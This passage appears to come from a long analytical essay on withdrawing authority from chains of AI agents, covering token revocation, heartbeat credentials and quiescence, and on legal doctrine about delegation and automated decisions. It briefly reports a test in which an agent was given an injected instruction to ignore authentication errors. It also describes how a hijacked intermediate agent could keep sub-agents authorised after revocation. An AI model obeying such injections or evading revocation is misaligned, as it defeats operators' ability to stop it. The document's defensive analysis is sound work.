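During an incident, the company often won't know at first whether it is dealing with a mistake, a stolen key or an issuer that was never entitled. It could respond first with what Bertino and colleagues call a negative authorisation, which blocks a user's permissions without deleting them until it is lifted. The company could suspend S, and P too if it has doubts about P, then investigate before deciding which grants to delete. UCAN has no such suspension. Its revocations are permanent, so the company would have to issue new grants to any agent it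 had stopped by mistake.

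## How quickly a withdrawal takes effect

Suppose S receives a 15-minute token just before noon, and O withdraws its grant to S at noon. Unless supplier A learns of the withdrawal, it will keep accepting the token until about 12:15. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares tokens to cached copies of data. Each token records a permission that existed when the issuer signed it, and that record may since have gone out of date.

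### The longest a withdrawn grant stays usable

Let *r* be the token's remaining lifetime, *c* the interval between the verifier's status checks, and *d* the delay before a check shows the withdrawal. In the worst case, S can keep using the token for

*E* = min(*r*, *c* + *d*).

For a chain of grants, *r* runs to the earliest expiry time in the chain.

If supplier A checks every 60 seconds and the delay is two seconds, S can keep making calls for at most 62 seconds, or 620 calls at ten a second. If the token had only 20 seconds left at noon, S could make 200 calls. Without any status checks, S could continue for the full 15 minutes and make 9,000 calls.

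A person who clicks once a second would make about 60 calls in the same minute, so delays that were tolerable for staff may not be tolerable for agents. But the number of calls is only a rough guide to the damage. S's 4,000-euro limit still applies across many calls if somebody keeps a running total, and a single call can delete a database.

### Lists, queries, notices and renewal

An issuer can publish a signed revocation list of the credentials it has withdrawn, as Cooper et al. specify for X.509 certificates. Verifiers download the list at intervals and look up each credential in their own copy.

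In a status query, the verifier asks a server whether a credential is still valid. X.509 uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) for these queries, and OAuth uses token introspection. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) lists an exposure of 15–60 minutes for introspection, but that is the lifetime of a typical token. A verifier that queries the server before every call would detect a withdrawal almost at once, as long as the server responds.

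A compressed status list, such as the World Wide Web Consortium's Bitstring Status List, assigns each credential one bit in a long list, where 1 means withdrawn. A list covering a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, and much less afterwards if few are withdrawn. The verifier downloads the whole list, so the issuer cannot tell which agent the verifier is dealing with.

The issuer can notify verifiers of a withdrawal without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how to deliver signed security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked". Software on the agent's side can also subscribe to these events. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a component that keeps an agent's private keys in secure hardware and destroys them when the identity provider reports a revocation.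 The agent then can't use a token bound to those keys, even at a supplier that hasn't received the notice.

The issuer can also give out very short-lived tokens and stop renewing them.

| Method | What must be reachable | If it isn't | Longest use of a withdrawn grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | the download server, at each refresh | the verifier relies on its old copy until that is too old, then must refuse or allow | time between issues plus time between downloads |
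| Status query | the status server, at each check | the verifier must refuse or allow | time between checks plus the server's own delay |
| Compressed status list | the download server or a cache, at each refresh | same as for a revocation list | time between updates plus time between downloads |
| Pushed notice | every verifier, when the issuer withdraws the grant | the verifier keeps accepting the grant | delivery delay, or the remaining lifetime if the notice is lost |
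| Short lifetime | the issuer, whenever an agent renews | agents lose access as their tokens expire | the remaining lifetime |

The remaining lifetime is an upper limit in every row, so even a company that relies on notices should keep its tokens short.

### The load from renewals

Shorter lifetimes mean more work for the issuer. With 10,000 agents that each renew once per lifetime, the load would be:

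| Token lifetime | Renewals per second | Most calls after withdrawal, at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 11 | 9,000 |
| 5 minutes | 33 | 3,000 |
| 60 seconds | 167 | 600 |
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 50 |

These averages assume that renewals are spread evenly. If all the agents start at 9:00, the issuer may receive 10,000 requests at once every time their tokens expire, unless the agents vary their renewal times. Agents also have to renew a little early to avoid interruptions. Checking status before every call would create a much heavier load, at 100,000 queries a second, whereas a revocation list needs only one download per verifier at each refresh.

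Parakhin proposes limiting how many times a token can be used instead of how long it lasts. A token good for 50 calls allows at most 50 calls after withdrawal, however fast the agent works. In his simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step, a 60-step lifetime allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls and a 50-use limit allowed 50. The results were identical in all ten runs, so they mainly confirm the arithmetic.

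At ten calls a second, S would use up a 50-call token in five seconds, so the issuer would handle as many renewals as with a token that expires after five seconds. A slow agent would renew less often, but it could also keep unused calls for days. The token therefore needs an expiry time as well, and if several suppliers accept it, they need a shared count of the calls made.

### When a notice stops halfway

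A pushed revocation notice may pass through several systems before it reaches the gateway that allows or blocks an agent's calls. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when the last step fails. They used Keycloak to send notices to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but a network rule stopped one of them from passing it on. Its four gateways kept accepting the withdrawn permission, and 112 of 225 test calls went through, each creating a file or a database row. When the researchers removed the rule, the gateways received the update and blocked every call.

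The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in a second set on separate machines. The 49.8% share comes from the layout, in which half the gateways depended on the faulty connection, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults occur. But the test shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a revocation has taken effect.

In a smaller test, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls. When the revocation notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the notice didn't reach them, 344 calls went through and made 145 changes to files or databases. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting a revocation as complete only when every listed gateway has confirmed it and a check of the files and databases finds no further changes during a set period. This doesn't show whether gateways missing from the list have applied the revocation, so the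 company has to know where its grants are accepted.

### Refusing or allowing during an outage

If the status server doesn't answer, supplier A has to either refuse every request or allow requests without knowing whether their grants have been withdrawn. Refusing them all blocks legitimate orders along with withdrawn grants. Allowing them lets an attacker who can block the server keep using a withdrawn grant until it expires, which in S's case would raise the limit from 620 calls back to 9,000.

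Liu and colleagues also modelled ten revocation methods on 1,000 simulated gateways. With 20% suppression, refusing requests whenever a status check failed reduced availability for legitimate work by 20%. Checking every request took 600 messages per gateway. Pushing notices to gateways and letting them get missed updates from one another took about eight.

The choice can depend on the risk, as in the Authority Protocol. For example, the supplier could let S read quotes during an outage but hold S's orders. A short grace period is another compromise, but its length adds to the time S can keep using a withdrawn grant.

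### What outlives the grant

The bound *E* applies to new requests that a verifier checks. It doesn't cover everything an agent has already set in motion.

Other agents may hold copies of the credential. If S gave its bearer token to nine other agents, all ten could call at once, and 620 calls would become 6,200. An agent that was offline at noon may reappear later with an old credential, or somebody may restore an earlier version of an agent from a backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes checking each protected request against a central record of withdrawn authority. The system then refuses the next request from an agent that missed the withdrawal, and it gives a restored version a new identity without its old permissions. This works only if every protected action goes through the check.

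Agents also keep information they obtained before a withdrawal. If S read supplier A's confidential quote at 11:59, the withdrawal doesn't remove the price from S's memory or from a summary S sent to P. A gateway may reuse an "allow" decision it stored earlier, so it has to clear these decisions when a withdrawal arrives.

A withdrawal may also fail to stop calls already in progress. S might start a long database update at 11:59 that finishes at 12:10. If the database checks permission only at the start, the update will complete. Checking again just before the changes become permanent would stop it, but the database has to support this.

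Queued work can take effect long after the token stops being valid. Suppose S has reserved bearings at supplier A and scheduled a message that will turn the reservation into an order at 13:00. At noon, the company revokes S's token and ends its process, and the supplier acknowledges a request to cancel the task. The order may still go through at 13:00 if the queue has already accepted the message and nobody rechecks the authority behind it.

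### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what it would take to confirm that no such work remains. They call the result "root-scoped quiescence". It means that one original grant, such as the finance service's grant to O, can no longer cause any new protected action. Other work can continue. The procedure is as follows:

1. The company permanently records that the current version of the grant has ended. Nobody can issue new permissions under it after this "cut".
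2. Each service installs a "fence" at the last point where it can still refuse an action. The fence rejects anything that relies on the old version.
3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before its fence and closes or completes the remaining work.
4. The company matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it. Otherwise, two services could both report empty queues while a message was travelling between them.

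If an agent also has sufficient authority from E, it can continue its work only after the system explicitly switches it to that authority, and deleting O's name from the record isn't enough.

The outcome is "not quiescent" if something is known to be running, "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and "quiescent" otherwise. A timeout never counts as success. Quiescence does not reverse orders that a service accepted before its fence.

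The guarantee depends on a complete list of services and communication channels, reliable records, and a fence on every route to a protected action. If supplier A offers no way to inspect or block its queued work, the outcome remains indeterminate. This will probably be common when agents use outside services.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 test cases on a local system, and all gave the expected results. Late actions took effect in both cases that relied on cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The system refused late actions when it used both a cut and a fence. A separate program rejected all 44 records that had been altered to look consistent. The tests involved no remote services, so they support the logic of the procedure but don't show how long it would take in a real company.

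### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake makes an agent's credential depend on regular messages from the agent that granted it. In the purchasing example, O would send S a short signed message, called a "heartbeat", every ten seconds. S would attach the latest heartbeat to each request and sign the request with its own key. Supplier A would check both signatures and reject any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old. To withdraw S's authority, O would only have to stop sending heartbeats.

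If *a* is the maximum age of a heartbeat, *h* the interval between heartbeats and *ε* the largest difference between the two clocks, S can continue for at most

*a* + *h* + *ε*.

With the default settings, the limit is 40 seconds plus the clock difference, or about 400 calls at ten a second. The supplier needs only O's public key and a clock to enforce it, so it holds even if the network between the company and the supplier fails.

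In tests, every withdrawal took effect within 39.2 seconds, under the predicted maximum of 40. In another experiment, five agents made 48 calls in the 11.9 seconds after their orchestrator stopped, and none after that. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued. An agent given an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors kept trying, but all ten of its calls failed.

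Deochake's reported 90-fold improvement over OAuth compares a 40-second delay with a token that lasts an hour. Against a 60-second token, the improvement is 1.5-fold. The stronger argument for heartbeats is that one signature from O serves all its agents. Sending heartbeats to 10,000 agents would take about 1.7 megabytes every ten seconds, without a separate renewal for each agent.

The drawback is that O must keep running. If O crashes, all its agents lose access as if somebody had revoked them. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, agents failed only 0.15% of legitimate attempts. But the simulation assumed that losses were independent, and a real outage could block every heartbeat at once.

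The design also assumes that attackers cannot extract O's heartbeat key from secure hardware. If they do, they can sign new heartbeats, and the company has to tell every verifier to stop accepting the key. A supplier whose clock runs slow can also mistake old heartbeats for fresh ones.

In longer chains, a hijacked agent could keep the agents below it authorized after its own parent withdraws, because the published verification procedure checks only the heartbeat from an agent's immediate parent. After O stops signing heartbeats for S, a hijacked S could continue to sign them for P, unless the supplier also required a fresh heartbeat from O or S's hardware refused to sign without one. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all the agents below the root lost access within 16 seconds, but checking only the parent's heartbeat doesn't guarantee this if an agent in the middle is hijacked.

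### Reducing authority without revoking it

Restricting an agent is a milder step than suspending it. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, separate the permissions an agent has received from those it can use at the moment. ("ZTA" stands for zero trust architecture, in which systems check each request instead of trusting whoever is inside the network.) The usable permissions are

*E*ₜ = *D* ∩ *C*ₜ ∩ *K*ₜ.

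*D* is what the delegation chain allows, *C*ₜ is what the policy currently allows on this branch of the work, and *K*ₜ is what the policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and the relevant agents above it. New reports can shrink or restore the usable permissions but never extend them beyond *D*.

For example, a report that O may be compromised could stop P from placing orders but still let it read quotes, even though P's credential hasn't changed. In the other direction, if P reads a malicious document, the policy can restrict S's work that depends on P without affecting S's other tasks. In the strictest mode, the affected branch might be able to read only diagnostic files. Once the company has dealt with the problem, it can lift the restriction without reissuing any grants.

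If a required report is missing or too old, the default is to refuse the action. Khan and Syed assume that reports are accurate and that every protected action goes through a trusted gateway. Their model doesn't detect attacks or stop calls already in progress, and how soon a restriction takes effect depends on how quickly the report reaches the gateway. They illustrate the rules with worked examples but report no measurements, so it is unclear how much the approach would slow agents down or how often it would block legitimate work.

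### What OAuth, MCP and A2A offer now

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard itself recognises that when an OAuth client revokes a token at the issuing server, some other servers may be notified later than others. A supplier that checks only the signature and expiry time may never be notified. A newer draft, Global Token Revocation, lets the server report when revocation is complete, but the report covers the issuer's own tokens and sessions, not every gateway that might still accept them.

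Some products have only early support for pushed notices. Keycloak 26.7 can send them, but its documentation describes the feature as experimental.

MCP's optional authorisation layer uses OAuth, so it has the same limits. Liu and colleagues found that neither the June 2025 version of MCP nor A2A provides a complete way to revoke access across several gateways. Both protocols support cancelling tasks, but Zhu and Wang note that a cancellation is only a request. In MCP, a task's status may not update immediately, and A2A guarantees only an attempt to stop the work.

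*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes routing every delegation and every use of a credential through a server. Agents never receive the underlying credentials. They send requests to the server, which checks the delegation and makes the call for them, so it can refuse the next request after a withdrawal. The withdrawal takes effect much sooner than it would if the system had to wait for a token to expire, but a server outage would stop all the agents. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

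With current tools, the purchasing company could give S five-minute tokens and ask supplier A to check their status before accepting an order. Supplier A could let S read quotes without that check. S might then read quotes for up to five minutes after a withdrawal, but it could place new orders only until the status server recorded the withdrawal. The company would still have to ask the supplier to cancel anything S had already scheduled.

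## When administrative law lets a delegate delegate

A signed grant can specify whether its holder may pass a permission on, but a statute often doesn't. Parliament may give a tax commissioner the power to demand documents without specifying whether anyone else may use it. If a taxpayer objects that the wrong person issued a demand, a court has to decide what the statute allows. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, has a long line of cases on this question.

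The cases start from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate." Keyes, in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law*, traces it to the thirteenth century, when the jurist Bracton applied it to the king's judges and to attorneys acting for clients. The reasoning was that whoever confers a power chooses the recipient for personal qualities, and the recipient defeats that choice by passing the power on, which is called sub-delegation. In administrative law, ministers and agencies count as delegates because they get their powers from the legislature.

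### A presumption about what a statute means

Willis argued in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare* (1943) that the maxim is a presumption about what a statute means, not a fixed rule of law. If a statute gives a decision to a named authority, a court first reads the statute as if the word "personally" followed the name. It then considers whether the statute's language, scope or purpose shows that the legislature meant "or any person authorized by it" instead.

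Willis gave three reasons for starting with "personally". First, unlike the longer phrase, it adds nothing to what the legislature wrote. Second, an official needs statutory permission to interfere with people's rights, and permission given to one official doesn't extend to another. Third, the legislature may have picked the authority for its special abilities. Willis thought the third reason was weak in modern government, because everyone knows that some unnamed official will exercise many of the powers given to the "Minister of Justice". He therefore thought slight evidence should be enough to rebut the presumption, and observed that courts had usually allowed government bodies to delegate.

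Express permission in a statute is the simplest way to rebut the presumption against subdelegation. The UK's Local Government Act 1972, for example, expressly lets councils delegate decisions. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) warns that a council must still follow the act's detailed requirements, such as the rule that a planning committee decides by simple majority.

Permission to delegate can also follow by necessary implication. During the Second World War, Canada's government had the power to make regulations for the country's defence, and it let a Controller of Chemicals make some of them. Most of the judges in the Supreme Court of Canada found no permission for this in the statute's wording but inferred it from the circumstances, because the government could hardly have run the war effort otherwise. *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing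 from the Australian Government Solicitor, describes a 2020 case about a land council that could do all things "necessary or convenient" for its functions. Most of the High Court's judges held that these general words could include delegating one of those functions.

A task's administrative character may also rebut the presumption. In an English case from 1880, a statute let an inspector "procure" samples of food, and the inspector sent someone else to the shop. The court accepted this because inspectors had many other duties, and making them visit every shop in person would have limited a very useful law. But Willis notes that courts have applied the maxim even to acts that involve almost no discretion.

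Keyes studied later Canadian cases and found that wording and convenience didn't explain them all, because courts also wanted to protect the people affected. In 1959, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a Montreal by-law that required the director of police to approve anyone seeking a certain licence. One judge objected that the by-law gave the director no standard for deciding. In 1953, the same court had let a city clerk issue late-opening permits to service stations by a fixed rotation, but not decide, on whatever evidence he found satisfactory, whom to leave off the list.

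English courts have similarly distinguished making policy from carrying it out. Hutchings describes a 2014 case about the Conservators of the River Cam, a body that met only four times a year. The court held that they could delegate individual prosecutions to their river manager, but not broad policy. One factor was that a criminal court would still decide each prosecution.

### Officials who act as the minister

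Ministers have far more powers than they can use in person. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that an official could exercise a minister's power to take possession of land, and that the official's act counted as the minister's own. In theory, the minister therefore delegates nothing, and the maxim against sub-delegation doesn't apply.

Parpworth (2020), in *Held to account*, nevertheless calls the principle an implied delegation, which fairly describes what happens in practice. But the theory matters legally, because a body that delegates a power must normally keep enough control for the decision to remain recognisably its own. *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, a Bar Council essay on the *Carltona* principle, points out that this requirement doesn't apply to ministers, because the official's decision is already the minister's.

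AGS identifies two grounds for the judgment. The minister answers to parliament for what the official does, and ministers have so many functions that they must act through officials. Courts have since relied on the second ground where the first fits less well. In Australia, the heads of government departments, who are public servants, can authorise junior staff to act for them. In England, a court let police officers set conditions for protests in Parliament Square on behalf of the Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, partly because there were so many protests to authorise.

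The principle has limits even when a statute doesn't mention any. The House of Lords held in a 1991 deportation case that the official has to be suitably senior. In 2014, a court accepted that a detective superintendent could act for a chief constable in reviewing a sex offender's indefinite duty to notify the police. Hutchings infers that a lower rank might not have been enough. According to AGS, ministers can't use the principle when their role is to review a decision by the head of their own department. Australian courts have also refused to apply it to some decisions with serious effects on individuals, particularly where the minister could have used an express power to delegate.

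### *R v Adams*

In July 1973, the British authorities detained Gerry Adams, later the leader of the political party Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. They held him under an interim custody order made by a junior minister. In 1975, he was convicted of two attempts to escape from lawful custody. The government later released a 1974 legal opinion suggesting that the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had to consider each order personally. Adams appealed, arguing that his custody had never been lawful.

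The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment in *R v Adams* (2020) explains why the judges unanimously quashed the convictions. The legislation dealt separately with making an order and signing it. Several ministers could sign, but the order was still one "of the Secretary of State". The court concluded that the Secretary of State had to make the decision personally. It also gave weight to the seriousness of detention without trial, and found no evidence that deciding each case would have been an impossible burden.

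Lord Kerr, who gave the judgment, also thought that courts should not presume that *Carltona* applies, though he didn't need to settle this to decide the case. He thought they should look instead at the legislation's structure and wording and at the importance of the subject. Hutchings had written four years earlier that such a presumption existed. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* suggests that officials might have to reconsider if they had generally assumed they could act for ministers.

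The Bar Council essay objects that officials can't easily tell in advance which decisions are serious enough to need a minister. For instance, approving a breathalyser is a technical task, but a faulty device could send an innocent driver to prison. According to the essay, cautious officials will pass more decisions up to ministers, causing delays. This is a good argument against using seriousness as the only test, but the judgment also relied on the statute's wording and on the lack of an impossible burden on the minister.

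The UK government still considers the judgment wrong. Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams* explains that Parliament tried to reverse it retrospectively in a 2023 act. The High Court found those provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, the minister Baroness Anderson told Parliament (*European Convention on Human Rights*, 2026). A new bill would treat custody orders made by junior ministers as the Secretary of State's own, as if that had always been the law. The government argues in a written ministerial statement, *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the Secretary of State would have made the same decisions on the same material. That may be true, but it doesn't establish who was entitled to make them. The bill was due for its second reading in the House of Lords on 2 December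 2026, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *Bill to deliver truth for victims and better protections for veterans* (2026).

### Delegates and authorised officers in Australia

Australian law distinguishes clearly between a delegate, who decides in his or her own name, and an official authorised under *Carltona*, who decides in the name of the person who holds the power. AGS describes these differences:

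| | Delegate | Official authorised under *Carltona* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the authority comes from | usually an express power to delegate | an implied power, often based on administrative necessity |
| Whose decision it is | the delegate's | the power-holder's |
| How the person signs | in his or her own name | with the power-holder's signature, or "for" the power-holder |
| Written document | usually required | advisable but not always necessary |
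| If the power-holder leaves office | the delegation continues | the authorisation may continue, but the cases are not fully settled |

The term "authorised officer" can be misleading. Many Australian statutes, for example in customs or biosecurity, let a senior official appoint authorised officers, who exercise the power in their own right, as delegates do. The law treats an official's act as somebody else's only when the official relies on the implied *Carltona* power.

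Because delegates must use their own judgement, the delegator can't tell them what to decide unless the statute allows it, and can't require them to consult someone first. The delegator can issue non-binding guidelines, limit the delegation to certain kinds of case, continue to use the power personally, or revoke the delegation. A delegation can cover everyone in a class of positions, such as all staff at a certain grade in one branch, and can include positions that don't exist yet.

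Under Australia's Acts Interpretation Act, the power to delegate stays with the person parliament chose, unless another statute permits sub-delegation. But a delegate who may not delegate further can sometimes still have others do the work. In a 1983 case, the Commissioner of Taxation had delegated his power to demand information to Deputy Commissioners, who then authorised tax office employees to exercise it for them. The High Court accepted this, noting that the Commissioner and his deputies could not personally deal with millions of tax assessments. Some of SPKI's designers similarly argued that a holder who may not delegate can still sign whatever somebody else sends.

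### Decisions a body has to make itself

Courts are much stricter about judicial and disciplinary powers. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a local board with disciplinary power over London dockers had left suspensions to its port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the board could not do this, because a body with judicial functions may delegate them only if the statute permits it, expressly or by necessary implication. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), the House of Lords reached the same result when a board had left a docker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee.

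Willis describes an earlier case, from 1936, in which a judge held that the General Medical Council could not leave the discipline of dentists to its executive committee, even though the statute allowed the council to act through that committee. The judge considered the power so important to the dentist and the profession that the whole council should exercise it.

The Cam case lists other factors that affect whether a body may delegate without express permission. One is whether the legislature gave someone the power because of their qualifications. Others are whether the decision is final, whether the body has a hierarchy of staff, and whether delegation is inevitable.

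A body can also keep a power in name while letting somebody else make the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister refused permission for mining on protected land under his policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. Hutchings reports that the court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had not really made the decision parliament had entrusted to him.

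How much independent judgement a body must keep is less clear. Willis compares two cases about English councils that licensed cinemas. One council banned every film that the British Board of Film Censors hadn't certified, and the court treated this as delegation. Another council had the same rule but kept the right to make exceptions, and the court accepted this arrangement. In 1976, the Court of Appeal accepted a similar one in London because the council could still ban films that the board had passed, even though it had never done so.

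A body may also adopt another's expert assessment. The Audit Commission, which rated English councils, automatically downgraded a council to "weak" if a separate inspectorate awarded its social services no stars. The Court of Appeal upheld the system in 2005. It distinguished *Lavender* because the inspectorate's method was transparent and objective, and it treated the commission as having adopted that method as its own.

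Two other cases that Hutchings discusses depended on what the decision-makers had considered. In one, a county council's lawyers had checked the drafting of a traffic order, but there was no evidence that anyone with authority had considered whether to make it. In the other, a council's cabinet adopted a committee's recommendation that all newly licensed taxis be wheelchair accessible. The Court of Appeal found the decision flawed because the cabinet had received too little information to judge for itself. The cabinet needed to know the main arguments, though not every detail.

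### Subordinates and outsiders in American law

American courts treat delegation to an agency's subordinates differently from delegation to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had let state regulators help decide where telephone companies must lease parts of their networks to competitors. The federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency may sub-delegate to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. To sub-delegate to an outside party, it needs affirmative evidence that Congress authorised it.

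The state regulators were public bodies, but they counted as outsiders because they didn't answer to the FCC. The court worried that sub-delegating to outsiders makes it harder to tell who is responsible for a decision, and that outsiders may have different goals. An agency could still ask outsiders for facts or advice, as long as it made the decision itself.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a private company's role in a fund that subsidises telephone and internet access. The company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the contributions that telecommunications companies must pay. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates, and the company must follow the FCC's rules. The majority therefore concluded that the company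 gave advice and the FCC made the decisions.

The 2004 case was about what Congress had authorised, whereas the 2025 case was about whether the Constitution permitted the arrangement. An agency that controls a private company well enough to satisfy the Constitution may still need permission from Congress to delegate decisions to the company.

### What the rules would require of a verifier

These cases concern public powers, and none involves a grant between AI agents, so the comparison that follows is analysis rather than law. A private company's purchasing falls mainly under contract and agency law. Still, the cases suggest what a verifier could ask for when one agent passes authority to another.

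| Requirement | Legal basis | Check on S's grant to P |
|---|---|---|
| A source of power | the maxim and the ways to rebut it | Did S receive the right to delegate from a principal that could confer it? |
| A permitted class of delegate | the seniority rule in *Carltona* cases, and *U.S. Telecom* | Does P belong to a category of agents that may receive this permission? |
| Retained control | *Lavender* and *Consumers' Research* | Can S or the company refuse what P proposes before it takes effect? |
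| A record | Australian instruments of delegation, and the traffic case | Who decided, in whose name, and on what information? |

If a grant doesn't mention delegation, the safest default is to assume it isn't allowed, which is also where Willis starts. The American approach suggests that the company could instead let S delegate to the company's own agents by default but require express permission for a contractor's agent. This would be convenient, but the supplier would need a reliable way to tell the two groups apart. It would also be risky for payments, because an agent that belongs to the company isn't necessarily suitable for every task.

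As in Australian instruments, the right to delegate could name a class instead of listing individual agents. For example, O could allow S to delegate to "any sourcing agent on the company's register". That would cover an agent created five minutes later, as long as somebody other than S controls the register. The class should also depend on the permission, since an agent fit to read quotes may not be fit to approve a new supplier.

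An Australian statutory delegate's independence would be a poor model for P, because the company probably wants to require P to consult O before an unusual purchase. Requiring a statutory delegate to consult in this way would be improper unless the statute allowed it, but it is an ordinary safeguard in an agent system.

Retained control is difficult to verify. The supplier could check that a large order carries O's approval as well as P's request, but O might approve everything P sends. In the 1976 film case, the court accepted a veto that nobody had used. A company that wants protection from mistakes should ask for more. It could require O to receive the quote and the reason for the purchase before approving, and test whether O ever refuses a bad order.

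The record should distinguish an agent that acts in its own name from one that acts as somebody else. An OAuth token that names the subject but not the acting agent resembles a letter an official signs in the minister's name. AGS considers it good practice for the official to add their own name, although the law doesn't strictly require it. For agents, naming the one that acted seems essential, because the company needs to know which agent to stop.

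*Adams* also shows why the record should separate making a decision from signing it. A junior minister was allowed to sign the custody order, so checking the signature against a list of permitted signers would not have revealed the fault, which was that the Secretary of State had not considered the case. If the finance service has to approve a purchase and O only issues the order, the supplier should ask for evidence of that approval as well as O's signature.

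## Automated decisions and the effect of an invalid delegation

Suppose a city council runs the purchasing system, and a statute gives the council's purchasing director the power to place orders. The director sets up O, and O brings in S and P. If a rival supplier challenges one of P's orders, a court has to decide whether the director delegated anything before it can decide whether the delegation was valid.

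### Tool, delegate or the maker's power

On one view, the software is a tool and the director made every decision. Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compared machine learning with the weights and measures that governments have long relied on. The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr gave three reasons for treating algorithms this way: algorithms have no interests of their own, officials ultimately control what algorithms are told to achieve, and algorithms usually work as measuring instruments, which the law already allows. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) reports these reasons and disputes them.

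Casale accepts this for software that follows fixed rules but not for machine learning. A learning system adjusts its own internal settings, may learn unwanted correlations, and cannot explain its reasoning. A tool that Durham police used to predict reoffending had 4.2 million decision points. S is even less like a measuring instrument, because its model also selects which other agents to involve.

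Treating software as a delegate raises a different problem. A delegate in the strict sense takes over legal responsibility for the decision, and software cannot be legally responsible for anything. Casale therefore turns to the *Carltona* principle, under which responsibility stays with the minister, and proposes applying its limits to machine learning:

- **Seriousness.** After *Adams*, courts could allow software to make minor decisions but not, for example, to predict who will commit a crime.
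- **Seniority.** An official has to be senior enough for the decision. For software, the equivalent would be technical quality, and at the very least it must not be so flawed that no reasonable minister would use it.
- **Accountability.** In *Bourgass* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that prison authorities could not extend solitary confinement beyond 72 hours on the Secretary of State's behalf, because their link to the ministry was too weak. A court could ask the same about software from a private supplier.

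This proposal is attractive because a court would only have to decide whether the minister could leave the decision to software, without having to understand how the model reached its answer.

Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, is more cautious in *AI and Public Law*. He warned government lawyers not to assume that *Carltona*, or a statutory power to delegate to people, covers software. Legislators have rarely thought about automated decisions, so a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions with software. That may be easy to answer if a person actively decides with the software's help, but it is harder if the software decides alone or if a person supervises the system without taking part in individual cases.

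Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, criticises the rule against delegation. The rule was ostensibly meant to keep discretion and political accountability with the chosen decision-maker, but it has become permissive and now makes extensive delegation easier. Butler concludes that the rule faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions. If so, simply extending *Carltona* to software would further loosen a rule that is already permissive. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, notes that public law holds a human responsible for statutory powers by default, and advises lawyers to doubt that such powers can be automated until the software meets public law's standards.

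Sales's question seems the right place to start because a legislature can answer it. Australia's Migration Act, for instance, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats those decisions as the minister's own. This settles whose decision it is, but the provision was not written with programs that assign work to other programs in mind.

A third possibility is that the power has in effect passed to whoever made the software. Zerilli quotes the legal scholar Marion Oswald as saying that staff who blindly follow their organisation's own algorithm may be unlawfully restricting their discretion, while staff who blindly follow an outside company's algorithm may be unlawfully delegating the decision. Such a transfer of power is plausible if the company also runs the system and sets its rules, but less so for P's order, because the company that trained P's model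 knew nothing about the council or its suppliers.

The legal requirements for a chain of agents depend on which of these views applies. If O, S and P are all tools, the grants between them are internal operations of one system, and the only legal question is whether the director could use such a system. If they are more like delegates, each grant needs a legal basis. If the power has passed to an outside company, the American rule on outsiders would require evidence that the legislature authorised the transfer.

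### How much a person has to do

Keeping a person involved avoids some of these problems, but only if that person makes the decision. According to Sales, the official should exercise meaningful oversight, have the authority and competence to change the result, and consider all the relevant data. Casale doubts this is reliable because people tend to defer to computers. In one experiment she cites, people helped by a faulty automated system were right 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without it.

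The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test, treating a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. But the act is about protecting personal data, so passing its test doesn't establish that the council had the power to let software place orders.

### A letter that nobody had decided on

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the question of whether a computer's output is a decision. The tax office had told Mr Pintarich by letter that he could settle his debt by paying a lump sum of about 839,000 Australian dollars, including interest. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. An official had entered information into a template system and had not checked the letter it produced.

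The Full Federal Court held, by two votes to one, that the office had never decided to waive the remaining interest. As Casale summarises the test, a decision needs both a mental element and an outward expression. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed.

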